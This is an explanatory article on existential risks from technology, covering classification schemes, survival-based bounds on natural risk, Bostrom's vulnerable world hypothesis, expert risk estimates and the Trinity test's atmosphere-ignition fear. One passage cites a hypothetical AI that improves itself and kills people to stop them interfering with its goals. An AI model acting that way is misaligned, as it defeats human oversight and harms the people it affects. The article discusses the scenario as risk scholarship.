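# Existential risks from technology: uncontrolled inventions, dangerous experiments and slow problems that rival countries fail to solve

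## The three kinds of existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Writers on the subject often sort these risks into three kinds by origin: nature, human actions with unintended consequences, and hostile acts. Technology plays a part in the last two. Unintended harm tends to arise in one of two ways. A few people may make an invention or run an experiment that gets out of control, for example if researchers alter a virus and it escapes from their laboratory. Or many people may use a technology, such as burning coal and oil, whose damage builds up over decades while the countries responsible cannot agree to stop.

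### Extinction, existential risk and global catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He based this on two scales, scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group in danger, which can be one person, a local population, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly each member of the group would fare. Bostrom calls a risk endurable if people can recover from the damage or find a way to cope, and terminal if it kills them or cripples their lives beyond repair. Existential risks are both global and terminal, whereas a car theft is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal.

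The simplest case is extinction, which a large enough asteroid could cause. But humanity could also permanently lose its potential while people survive. Bostrom's example is a world government that uses advanced surveillance or mind control to defeat every revolt, permanently halting human development. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) also counts a worldwide collapse of civilisation as existential if humanity never recovers. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) calls the two halves of the definition extinction risk and stagnation risk.

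Ord's definition refers to the potential of humanity, while Bostrom's refers to Earth-originating intelligent life. The definitions are closer than they look. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, by Convergence Analysis, cites Ord's explanation that the focus on humanity does not exclude the value of other animals or of any species that might succeed ours.

Whether a collapse would be permanent is much harder to judge than the deaths it would cause. Earlier generations would already have used the most accessible coal, oil and ores, which might keep the survivors from ever rebuilding. Bostrom adds that rebuilding could also be easier than building civilization the first time, if enough technical knowledge survived. Judging whether a given collapse would be existential therefore requires forecasting a kind of recovery that nobody has ever observed.

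A global catastrophe, by contrast, does serious harm worldwide but leaves recovery possible. The influenza pandemic of 1918 is an example. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), a collection of essays by specialists, gives rough thresholds. A disaster that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would not qualify, while one that killed 10 million or cost $10 trillion would, even if some region escaped unharmed. Bostrom and Cirkovic deliberately leave the range in between vague. They also use the term more broadly, counting existential risks as the worst kind of global catastrophic risk. Keeping the two terms separate makes clear whether humanity could recover.

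The same physical process can be an endurable risk or an existential one, depending on how severe it is. Bostrom lists the thinning of the ozone layer and moderate global warming among the endurable risks. In the same paper, he includes runaway warming, in which each rise in temperature causes a further rise, among the ways intelligent life on Earth might end. Warming is an existential risk only through its most extreme outcomes, so an argument that it will do great damage does not by itself show that it is existential.

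Bostrom also considers subjective probability, which is how likely an outcome is on the evidence available to those who must decide. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people feared that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because the people who ran it had to act on what they knew then. Bostrom and Cirkovic reason in the same way about particle colliders, which smash particles together at high energy. They compare the situation to a cave that may contain a lion. Someone who cannot tell whether it does has good reason to stay outside, even if the cave is empty.

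On this usage, ignorance alone is enough to create a risk. That seems right for a decision-maker, since the alternative would be to call the first bomb test safe because of knowledge that came later. Some imaginable dangers still deserve less attention than others, because a subjective probability can be extremely small and further study can make it smaller. People have learned to manage most other hazards by trial and error, but they can't do that with existential risks because nobody would be in a position to try again after a catastrophe.

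### Nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts

As Torres points out, a risk is existential because of its consequences, regardless of its origin or likelihood. The cases below are grouped by origin, as in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, into risks from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. The book's chapters on risks from nature cover supervolcanic eruptions, asteroids and comets, and exploding stars and other dangers from space. Unintended consequences include climate change, pandemics, artificial intelligence (AI), high-energy physics experiments and social collapse. Hostile acts include nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, totalitarian government, and nanotechnology, which might one day allow people to build weapons molecule by molecule.

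The editors offer this arrangement "for convenience only" and point out its flaws. An earthquake is a natural event, but the number of people it kills depends heavily on where people put their cities and how they build them; if everyone lived in tents, earthquakes would do little harm. A nuclear bomb is a human-made hazard, but wind and rain affect where the fallout lands and whether a firestorm starts. A hazard can also change category over time. Famine once came mainly from drought or a shortage of prey, and now comes more often from market failure, war and social breakdown. Baum, in a review of the book for *Risk Analysis*, reasonably describes the categories as fuzzy but helpful for organising the material.

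Torres and Ord also use three headings, but different ones. Torres's are risks from nature, accidental by-products of human activity, and the misuse of dual-use technology, which can serve good or bad ends. For example, the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Ord's are natural risks, anthropogenic (human-made) risks, and future risks. Four familiar dangers are classified as follows.

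| Danger | Bostrom and Cirkovic | Torres | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | Nature | Nature | Natural |
| Global warming | Unintended consequences | Accidental by-products | Anthropogenic |
| Engineered pandemic | Hostile acts | Misuse of dual-use technology | Future |
| AI | Unintended consequences | Misuse of technology while AI is a tool; an agent in its own right once it reaches human-level intelligence | Future |

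Technology falls under more than one heading in every column, but for different reasons. Bostrom and Cirkovic sort risks mainly by intention. Ord separates anthropogenic from future risks by time, so nuclear war and climate change share a heading because people can already cause both, even though only nuclear war involves an enemy. Torres sorts risks by whether somebody is using a powerful tool. Torres counts mistakes as misuse, since an agent may cause a catastrophe through "error or terror", and thinks far more people could do so by error than by terror.

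An engineered pandemic is hard to classify because it could start with an accident or an attack. In his foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, the astronomer Martin Rees warned that synthetic biology might let people make lethal agents cheaply, either deliberately or by mistake. The book's chapter on biotechnology is in the part on hostile acts, although the harm from a laboratory accident is unintended. It makes more sense to classify each scenario than the technology itself. A virus that researchers release by accident belongs with unintended consequences, while the same virus released by a terrorist belongs with hostile acts.

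A second difficulty bears more directly on what anyone should do. Bostrom and Cirkovic put collider experiments and climate change under the same heading, as does Torres, who mentions the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. The two risks have little in common beyond the absence of malice. A small organisation can switch off a collider in an afternoon, whereas climate change comes partly from cars and power stations all over the world, which nobody can switch off and which are used by people who mostly will never meet.

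No threefold scheme has become standard, and several writers classify the risks differently. Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts existential risks by outcome. A "bang" is a sudden extinction, accidental or deliberate, and a "crunch" is a permanent halt to development while human life goes on. In a "shriek" humanity develops far beyond its present state but realises only a narrow part of what is desirable, and in a "whimper" it develops that far but slowly loses what it values. *Apocalypse Next* (2024), from the Institute of Economic Affairs in London, sorts risks by cause under more than three headings, including natural risks that people have made worse and crises that nobody planned. Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, start from the damage, asking which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people did not prevent or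 contain it. An asteroid, a supervolcano and a nuclear war may all block sunlight and ruin harvests, so a way of producing food without sunlight would help against all of them.

That last observation shows a limit of sorting risks by cause. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* goes further, arguing that a focus on hazards, the separate causes of disaster, is too narrow a view of existential risk and may limit the policies that governments consider. The criticism is convincing when the question is how to survive a disaster of any origin, but less so when the question is how to prevent one, because the people who might start a disaster are usually the ones best placed to prevent it.

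### Who triggers the harm, and what they know

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, designed their classification around prevention. They picture three layers of defence. People can prevent a catastrophe, respond to it before it becomes global, or be resilient enough that some of them survive and rebuild. Let *c* be the probability that a given danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe. Let *g* be the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. The probability of extinction from that danger is

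*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*.

To take invented figures, if *c* is 10%, *g* is 50% and *e* is 2%, then *p* is 0.1%. Halving any one of the three factors halves *p*. The origin of a risk mainly affects *c*. The paper covers only extinction, but other existential risks can be sorted by origin in the same way.

People generally notice when something harms them, and stop doing it or make others stop. A process can threaten everyone only if this habit fails to prevent it. The habit can't prevent natural risks because nobody starts them. For risks that people do start, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask how many people it takes, and what those people know and intend. The answers form a grid of six cells.

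| State of knowledge and intention | Few people trigger the harm | Many people cause the harm |
|---|---|---|
| They do not know of the harm | Unseen risk: a new kind of experiment has an effect that nobody imagined | Latent risk: people burn fossil fuels for decades before they realise the effect on the climate |
| They know of the harm but do not intend it | Accident risk: an engineered pathogen escapes despite safety precautions | Commons risk: countries know about global warming but do not act together to stop it |
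| They intend the harm | Malicious risk: terrorists release an engineered virus | Conflict risk: countries go to war |

The boundary between few and many is approximate. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest somewhere around a hundred thousand or a million people, and accept that a case near the line would have features of both categories. They think most plausible risks fall well to one side. Either one person, a company or a military unit might be enough, or it takes the population of a major power or of the whole world.

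The same weapon can fall into different categories. If a government launches nuclear missiles because a faulty warning system shows an enemy attack on its way, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class the resulting war as an accident. They class a nuclear war as a conflict if it begins as a conventional war and escalates until one side uses nuclear weapons on purpose. The 2008 book would cover both cases in its chapter on nuclear war, under hostile acts.

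Four of the cells make up the two branches of unintended harm from technology. Unseen and accident risks are the uncontrolled inventions and dangerous experiments, while latent and commons risks are the slow-moving problems. Rees had made much the same distinction in his foreword, between the damage that humanity does collectively, such as climate change and species loss, and the new power that technology gives to individuals and small groups.

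Within each branch, a risk moves from one cell to the next as people learn about it. Asbestos was a latent danger, though never an existential one, while builders used it widely without knowing that it made people ill. Fossil fuels were a latent risk until people understood that burning them warms the climate, and have since become a commons risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that this move is incomplete. If the climate is far more sensitive than expected, some of the danger is still latent.

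AI is harder to classify. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a system that improves itself with unforeseen speed and then kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. They call this an unseen risk because researchers knew of no learning algorithm that could behave this way. But in 2002 Bostrom had already described the risk of a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than people. A developer who has read that warning and builds the machine anyway is running an accident risk, even if the exact mechanism would come as a surprise. Physics experiments pose both foreseen and unseen risks. Bostrom names several disasters that a collider might conceivably cause, but his main worry is that the real danger could be one nobody has thought of, since physicists keep discovering strange phenomena.

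A small group that learns its experiment might be dangerous can often stop or add safeguards on its own. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend fail-safe design, operating routines that make accidents less likely, and insurance that would make the operators bear the expected cost. For harm that nobody has yet foreseen, they suggest regular searches for new dangers and cautious norms at institutions whose work might plausibly create them. If the harm comes from the ordinary habits of a billion people, no one person can end it, even once everyone knows about it. They need a way to act together, usually across many countries.

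### The two roles of conflict between countries

Conflict can directly cause a catastrophe, as when countries fight a nuclear war. It has this role in the bottom row of the grid. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write that the harm in most wars is intentional but only a means to something else, and that some settlement would generally have left everyone better off. War resembles a commons risk in this respect, because in both cases the parties fail to reach an available outcome that would be better for all of them.

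Conflict can also keep countries from solving a problem they share, and this is the role that matters for unintended harm. Even if two governments stay at peace for a century, the planet warms if each refuses to cut its emissions before the other does. Avin and colleagues list unresolved political conflicts as one of the things that undermine international cooperation, along with disagreement about how to divide the burden fairly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a regional war a "risk factor" because, even if it never spreads, it can make cooperation harder and so weaken the defences against many dangers unrelated to the war.

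The influence can also run in the other direction. Torres expects climate change and the loss of species to make states and other groups more likely to fight. If that is right, a slow problem could damage the cooperation that countries need to deal with it.

Rivalry between countries affects fast-moving risks as well as slow ones. Bostrom observes that engineers could, in principle, use nuclear technology only for peaceful reactors, which have no chance of destroying the planet. In practice, the United States and the Soviet Union built large arsenals, and with missiles ready to launch at short notice there is always some chance of a war that neither side wants. He fears the same course for nanotechnology, because a military race might not allow the careful design that could make an accident extremely unlikely. A government may even deliberately make its own systems more dangerous, because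 a threat that could get out of control is harder for a rival to ignore.

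## Why technology is thought to be the largest source

Many researchers conclude that technology accounts for most existential risk. They reason that humanity has survived natural hazards for a very long time, so the yearly chance that one of them causes extinction must be small. Humanity has no comparable record with nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. People also keep adding inventions and can rarely undo them, so even a small risk from each could add up. Bostrom made the first two points in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). All three points are open to objections. Estimates of the total risk this century run from about 1% to nearly 20%.

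### What humanity's long survival rules out

Human extinction has never happened, so no one can calculate its risk from past cases. Adding up the risks from known natural hazards would leave out any hazards that scientists have yet to discover. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) avoids both problems by estimating how large the total risk could have been, given that people are still here. It assumes that the yearly risk, *μ*, stays constant, so the probability of surviving for *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*), which shrinks as either the risk or the length of time grows.

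The genus *Homo*, which includes modern humans, Neanderthals and several older species, emerged about 2 million years ago. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues look for the yearly risk at which surviving that long would have had only a 10% chance. Setting *e*^(−*μt*) equal to 0.1 and solving for *μ* gives

*μ* = ln 10 ÷ *t* ≈ 2.3 ÷ 2,000,000,

or about 1 in 870,000 a year. Over a century that comes to about 1 in 8,700. The figure is an upper bound, so the true risk may be far lower. But things with a 10% chance happen often enough, so the paper also gives bounds by a much stricter standard, the risk at which humanity's survival would have been a one-in-a-million fluke.

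| Record of survival | Highest yearly risk, 10% standard | Highest yearly risk, one-in-a-million standard |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, counting an older fossil from Morocco, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The bound for the genus is the tightest, but it relies on the most generous reading of the record, because every species of *Homo* except *Homo sapiens* has died out. The record of *Homo sapiens* alone puts the limit at about 1 in 870 a century, or 1 in 140 by the stricter standard. Evidence from other mammals suggests that the real figure is lower than either. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for a typical mammal species is about 1 in 560,000 a year, or 1 in 5,600 a century, which is slightly above the bound for the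 genus and far below the others. Humans are also more numerous and widespread than most mammals, and eat a wider range of food.

A subtler objection is that only a species that has lasted long enough to develop science can study its own history, so it will always find that it survived, even if most species like it died young. Statisticians call this an observation selection effect. To see how much it could distort the result, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added a random step, such as the origin of language or writing, that a species must pass before it can study its past. If the step is equally likely to happen in any year, the bound of 1 in 87,000 loosens only to about 1 in 53,000, however rare the step is. The change is small because, if the risk of extinction were very high, nearly all the species that developed science would have done so unusually fast and would have a short history,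 whereas humans have a long one.

This correction fails if every species needs about as long as humans did, 200,000 years, to develop science, because every species that develops it will then have survived that long, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find it implausible that the time needed would vary so little. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This variation within one species is weak evidence about how early science could have begun. Better support comes from events too distant to have determined whether humans would exist to study them. Palaeontologists have identified 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

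The bound applies only to risks that have stayed constant or declined. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review, cites a warning by Baum (2023) that the bound leaves out how natural hazards would interact with the weak points of modern civilisation. An eruption that foragers survived might now cut off food and power to cities. Air travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack.

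Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern conditions can make natural risks worse, but argue that the bound still limits how much of the danger is natural. If a natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tightest bound, so most of the risk would come from those conditions.

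That is a good answer for extinction, but existential risk also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The survival of foragers is weak evidence about whether a civilisation would last, and farming, on which civilisation depends, is only about 10,000 years old. Applying the same formula to 10,000 years at the 10% standard gives an upper limit on the risk of permanent collapse of 1 in 4,300 a year, or roughly 1 in 43 a century.

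### Dangers without a long record

Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945. By the 10% standard, eighty-one years without extinction rule out only a yearly risk above 1 in 35, so the risk could still be high. A technology invented next year will have no record at all. A short record is compatible with almost any level of risk, including zero, so showing that technology is dangerous requires other evidence.

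Snyder-Beattie and colleagues base a rough calculation on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, well above every bound in the table. But the one in a thousand is an assumption, and 1962 was an exceptional year. Averaged over the eighty-one years since 1945, the risk from the crisis is about 1 in 240,000 a year, which is above the tightest bound but below all the others. They acknowledge that estimates of human-made risk are far more speculative than their estimate of natural risk.

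### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls, mostly white, and no black one so far. They cannot put a ball back, because widely shared knowledge is very hard to erase.

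Bostrom illustrates the danger by imagining that people could have made an atomic bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep such a simple method secret, but he could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. If a government had banned nuclear physics, people would have tried to guess the reason, and some would have succeeded. No government could have collected all the glass, metal and batteries in the world. Bostrom concludes that humanity was lucky that atomic bombs are hard to make.

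Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from preparing illegal acts, and they have no reliable way to solve global problems of cooperation. People and governments also have very different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills 15% of the world's population or cuts world economic output by more than half for over a decade. Such an event would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

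Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In Type 0, a technology has a hidden danger, and its developers set off a disaster by accident. His example is a physics experiment that converts the planet into another form of matter. The developers would go ahead even in a perfectly coordinated world, because they wrongly believe that the benefits outweigh the risks.

In Type 1, mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. The danger depends on both how easy and how destructive the act is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a germ that kills billions in that time, Bostrom expects civilisation would fall within a few years.

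In Type 2a, powerful actors, usually states, have a strong incentive to cause mass destruction. During the Cold War, neither side could expect to find and destroy all of the other's missile submarines, so an attacker would have faced retaliation. If the submarines had been easy to track, each government might have struck first for fear that the other was about to. In Type 2b, a great many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons such as money or convenience. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive to greenhouse gases that the world faces 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C. He suspects that half the world's population would do something collectively ruinous if it saved each of them as little as 1% of their income.

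Types 0 and 2b match the unseen risks and commons risks in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' grid. Most of the harm in the other two types is deliberate, but the distinction is less clear when rivals knowingly risk disaster. If a government runs a dangerous experiment because it fears that an enemy will run it first, Bostrom classes the vulnerability as Type 2a, even though nobody wants the disaster.

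Bostrom attributes the absence of black balls so far to luck. An urn with no black balls would have produced the same history, so we cannot tell from the record whether he is right. He also suggests that European inventions for crossing oceans and fighting far from home were a black ball for the Indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that by dating human-made existential risk from 1945, he plays down earlier genocides and Indigenous responses to them. The date is defensible as the point when people first gained the means to threaten all of humanity, but technology had already helped to destroy whole societies.

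In the online discussion *The vulnerable world hypothesis Nick Bostrom's new paper*, one commenter objected that the urn metaphor makes devastation look inevitable as long as people keep drawing balls, but accepted that Bostrom does not claim this. Bostrom recognises that the simple version leaves no room for choice, because nobody can tell a ball's colour before drawing it. He suggests imagining that the balls have different textures, which give some clue to their colour, and that strings connect some of them, so that drawing one invention pulls out others. If there are such clues, people can slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development.

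### How small risks add up

Suppose that each new invention has a probability *p* of causing an existential catastrophe, independently of the others. The probability of getting through *n* inventions safely is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p*, the risk from each invention, is 0.1%, a hundred inventions carry a total risk of 9.5%, and a thousand carry 63%. Cutting *p* to 0.01% lowers the risk from a thousand inventions to 9.5%, but ten thousand would still carry 63%. As long as *p* stays above some fixed positive level, the total risk approaches 100% as the number of inventions grows.

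The total risk need not climb that far if people get better at handling new technology. Suppose the first invention has a risk of 0.1% and each later one is 1% less risky than the last. The total then never goes above about 10%, however many inventions follow. Uncertainty about *p* also lowers the total. If *p* is equally likely to be zero or 0.2%, the average is still 0.1%, but the risk from a thousand inventions falls from 63% to 43% and can never pass 50%. Compounding is a good reason to take small risks seriously, but to show that disaster is inevitable, one would also have to show that the risks are real and that people will not learn to reduce them.

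The formula also leaves out inventions that make people safer. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that astronomers have worked out the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and that Ord puts the chance of one hitting the Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. If astronomers found one on course for the Earth, only a society with advanced technology could deflect it. ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2020), who argue that, in the long run, economic growth is likely to make society richer and able to spend more on its own safety.

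But humanity's survival record suggests that natural extinction risk is already low, so technology can reduce it only slightly. If that risk is at most 1 in 8,700 a century, a single invention with a 0.1% chance of causing extinction would cancel out almost nine centuries of perfect protection from natural hazards. Technology that protects against other technologies could be worth much more. Bostrom's examples are better ways to monitor disease outbreaks and detect secret weapons programmes.

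### Estimates of the total risk

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal poll of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks, which the Future of Humanity Institute hosted in Oxford in July 2008. The participants included leading experts on different risks and scholars from many disciplines, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Conference* page. They gave their best guesses of the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate for human extinction was 19% from all causes, 5% from weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 5% from superintelligent AI, 4% from all wars together, 2% from the worst engineered pandemic and 0.05% from the worst natural pandemic.

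After studying each risk, Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century is about one in six, with one in ten from AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics, as ÓhÉigeartaigh reports. These numbers are one person's judgement, and Ord meant them to show the right order of magnitude, not precise probabilities.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts, most of them specialists in particular risks, and 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records of predicting events over shorter periods. Over several months, the participants made forecasts alone and in teams, and exchanged written arguments before settling on their answers.

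| Estimate | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Conference participants, 2008 | Human extinction before 2100 | 19% (median) |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe in the coming century | about 17% |
| Experts in the tournament, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 6% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 1% (median) |

The estimates differ partly because Ord's figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe, while the others cover only extinction. They also come from different kinds of people. Those who attend a conference on catastrophe, or specialise in it, may do so because they already think it likely. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar events have happened, and human extinction has never happened. Months of argument in the tournament did little to bring the two groups closer together. Feedback cannot settle the disagreement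 either, because nobody would survive to check a correct forecast of extinction.

The wording of a question can also affect the answers. In a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published on AI, released by Grace and colleagues in 2024, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the share depended on how the question was worded.

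The 2008 poll is the weakest of these sources. Sandberg and Bostrom say that readers should take it "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some may have meant zero, and do not state how many people replied. The only natural hazard on their list was a pandemic, so the poll could not really compare nature with technology. Some participants wrote in asteroids and climate disasters themselves. The answers also give a reason not to treat all technological risk as accidental, since the median estimate for extinction through nanotechnology weapons was ten times that for a nanotechnology accident.

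The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. But even removing engineered pandemics altogether would only lower Ord's total from one in six to about one in seven, because most of it comes from AI. Anyone who doubts the total therefore has to challenge the figure for AI, which can't be based on past catastrophes of the same kind because there have been none.

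Even on the lowest of these estimates, technology is a larger risk than nature. The superforecasters' 1% is almost ninety times the survival bound on natural risk, which is 1 in 8,700 a century. The gap is much smaller on the most cautious reading of the record, which allows a natural risk of about 0.7% a century. But 0.7% is an upper limit, and the true natural risk is probably far lower, whereas the 1% is a best guess. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly describes extinction from natural causes as extremely unlikely and the dangers that people create as far more uncertain.

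### What counts as technology, and what counts as a loss

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticises the most influential work on existential risk, including Bostrom's and Ord's, for arbitrary categories and for values that few people share. The complaint about categories applies to the claim that technology is the largest source of existential risk. A nuclear war needs both bombs and governments willing to use them, so either could be called the source. Bostrom's 2019 paper defines technology so broadly that it includes ideologies and the design of institutions. That makes almost anything new that people do a technology, so the claim becomes true largely by definition. A narrower and more useful claim is that machines and techniques have enabled people to cause harm on a scale that nature rarely does, and that the likelihood of such harm depends on politics as well as engineering.

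Cremer and Kemp criticise the values used to judge what counts as a loss. They describe the dominant approach as a mixture of three beliefs: that people should explore ways of living beyond present human biology, that morality requires the greatest possible total of well-being, and that effects on the distant future often matter most. The second belief is a form of consequentialism, which under a quarter of philosophers accepted in a survey they cite. They point out that under Bostrom's definition, a future in which people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, and they doubt that many people would agree.

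The objection does not affect the comparison of extinction risks, since a person can accept the survival bound without holding any of those beliefs. But it matters a great deal for the other half of the definition, and for what people do about the risk. For Type 1 vulnerabilities, Bostrom considers near-total surveillance, in which everyone wears a device that streams video and sound for computers to analyse. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He says that he leaves aside most of the arguments against such a system. One of them follows from his own earlier example of a world government that uses surveillance to defeat every revolt.

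### Using or forgoing a risky technology

*The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) examines whether to adopt a technology that might either greatly improve human life or destroy civilisation. Baum compares the choice to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Someone healthy and comfortable would refuse, but someone ill and too poor to afford treatment might accept. Similarly, whether civilisation should take the risk depends on how large it is and how bad life would be without the technology.

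One of Baum's examples is a proposal to cool the planet by putting particles into the stratosphere to block some sunlight. The particles would last only five to ten years, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the work, temperatures would rise rapidly while people were still dealing with the first disaster. Baum thinks the combination could conceivably cause extinction. But without the particles, warming might eventually make parts of the world too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors, and the worse that prospect is, the stronger the case for taking the risk.

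Sometimes people cannot learn whether an action is wise by trying it. In 1974 astronomers at the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent a message towards stars 25,000 light years away. Any reply would take another 25,000 years to arrive, so humanity will not find out for tens of thousands of years whether sending the message was wise.

Forgoing technology for ever would not be safe either, because natural risks also accumulate. At the upper bound of 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of natural extinction over a million years is 68%. Bostrom regards a complete and permanent halt to invention as itself an existential catastrophe, a judgement that Cremer and Kemp reject. A short delay adds much less risk. At the same bound, putting off a dangerous technology for ten years adds at most about 1 in 87,000 to the risk of natural extinction, so if ten years of research would reduce the danger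 by more than that, waiting lowers the overall risk of extinction. Delay may do other harm, for instance if the technology would have cured a disease.

The dilemma does not arise for every technology. Baum says that fusion power, sustainable design and space colonisation promise large benefits without a significant risk of catastrophe. Bostrom thinks some other technologies are not worth their risks, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which might make nuclear energy slightly cheaper but would also make bombs easier to build. For the technologies in between, a cautious developer can wait, but waiting achieves little if less cautious developers go ahead. A rival's progress can then give the cautious developer a reason to take the risk too, and the people who would suffer from a mistake may have no say in the decision.

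## The first atomic bomb test and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 a physicist on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, asked whether the explosion could destroy the world by starting a nuclear reaction that spread through the air. His colleagues calculated that it could not, although nobody had ever measured such a reaction. They relied on that calculation when they tested the bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and it proved correct.

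### The question and the decision to go ahead

An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium or plutonium. Light nuclei can release energy by fusion, when they collide fast enough to join. In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, and discussed a more powerful weapon, in which the heat of a fission bomb would fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller asked whether the same heat could fuse the nitrogen in the air.

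Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, described the fear of igniting the atmosphere in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to become the laboratory's director, called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react and found it "incredibly unlikely". He recalled that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. But the physicists could not yet call ignition impossible, because no one had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

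Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos. The two apparently wrote a report in 1943, which remains unpublished. The analysis that physicists cite today dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the test, and it is unclear how much of it Teller and Konopinski had finished beforehand.

Oppenheimer and Compton discussed the danger beside a lake in Michigan. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they met in July 1943 and decided to continue while others worked out the risk, because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Wiescher and Langanke date the meeting to the summer of 1942, which fits Bethe's memory better.

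Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. It surrendered in May 1945, more than two months before the test. The original reason for taking the risk had gone, but others had replaced it. The war with Japan continued, and American officials wanted President Truman to know whether the bomb worked before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam.

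Few people had any say in whether to take the risk. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence that the scientists ever raised it with civilian leaders. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, knew of it by the time of the test, when the physicist Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Groves recalled being annoyed by the bets in an oral history excerpted on Slashdot. Bethe thought Fermi was joking to relieve the tension. But James Conant, a chemist and senior government adviser who watched the explosion, briefly thought the air had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

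In Germany, a cruder version of the question did reach Hitler. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction might continue without limit, and got no firm answer. Speer wrote that the idea displeased Hitler, though that was not why the German project stalled.

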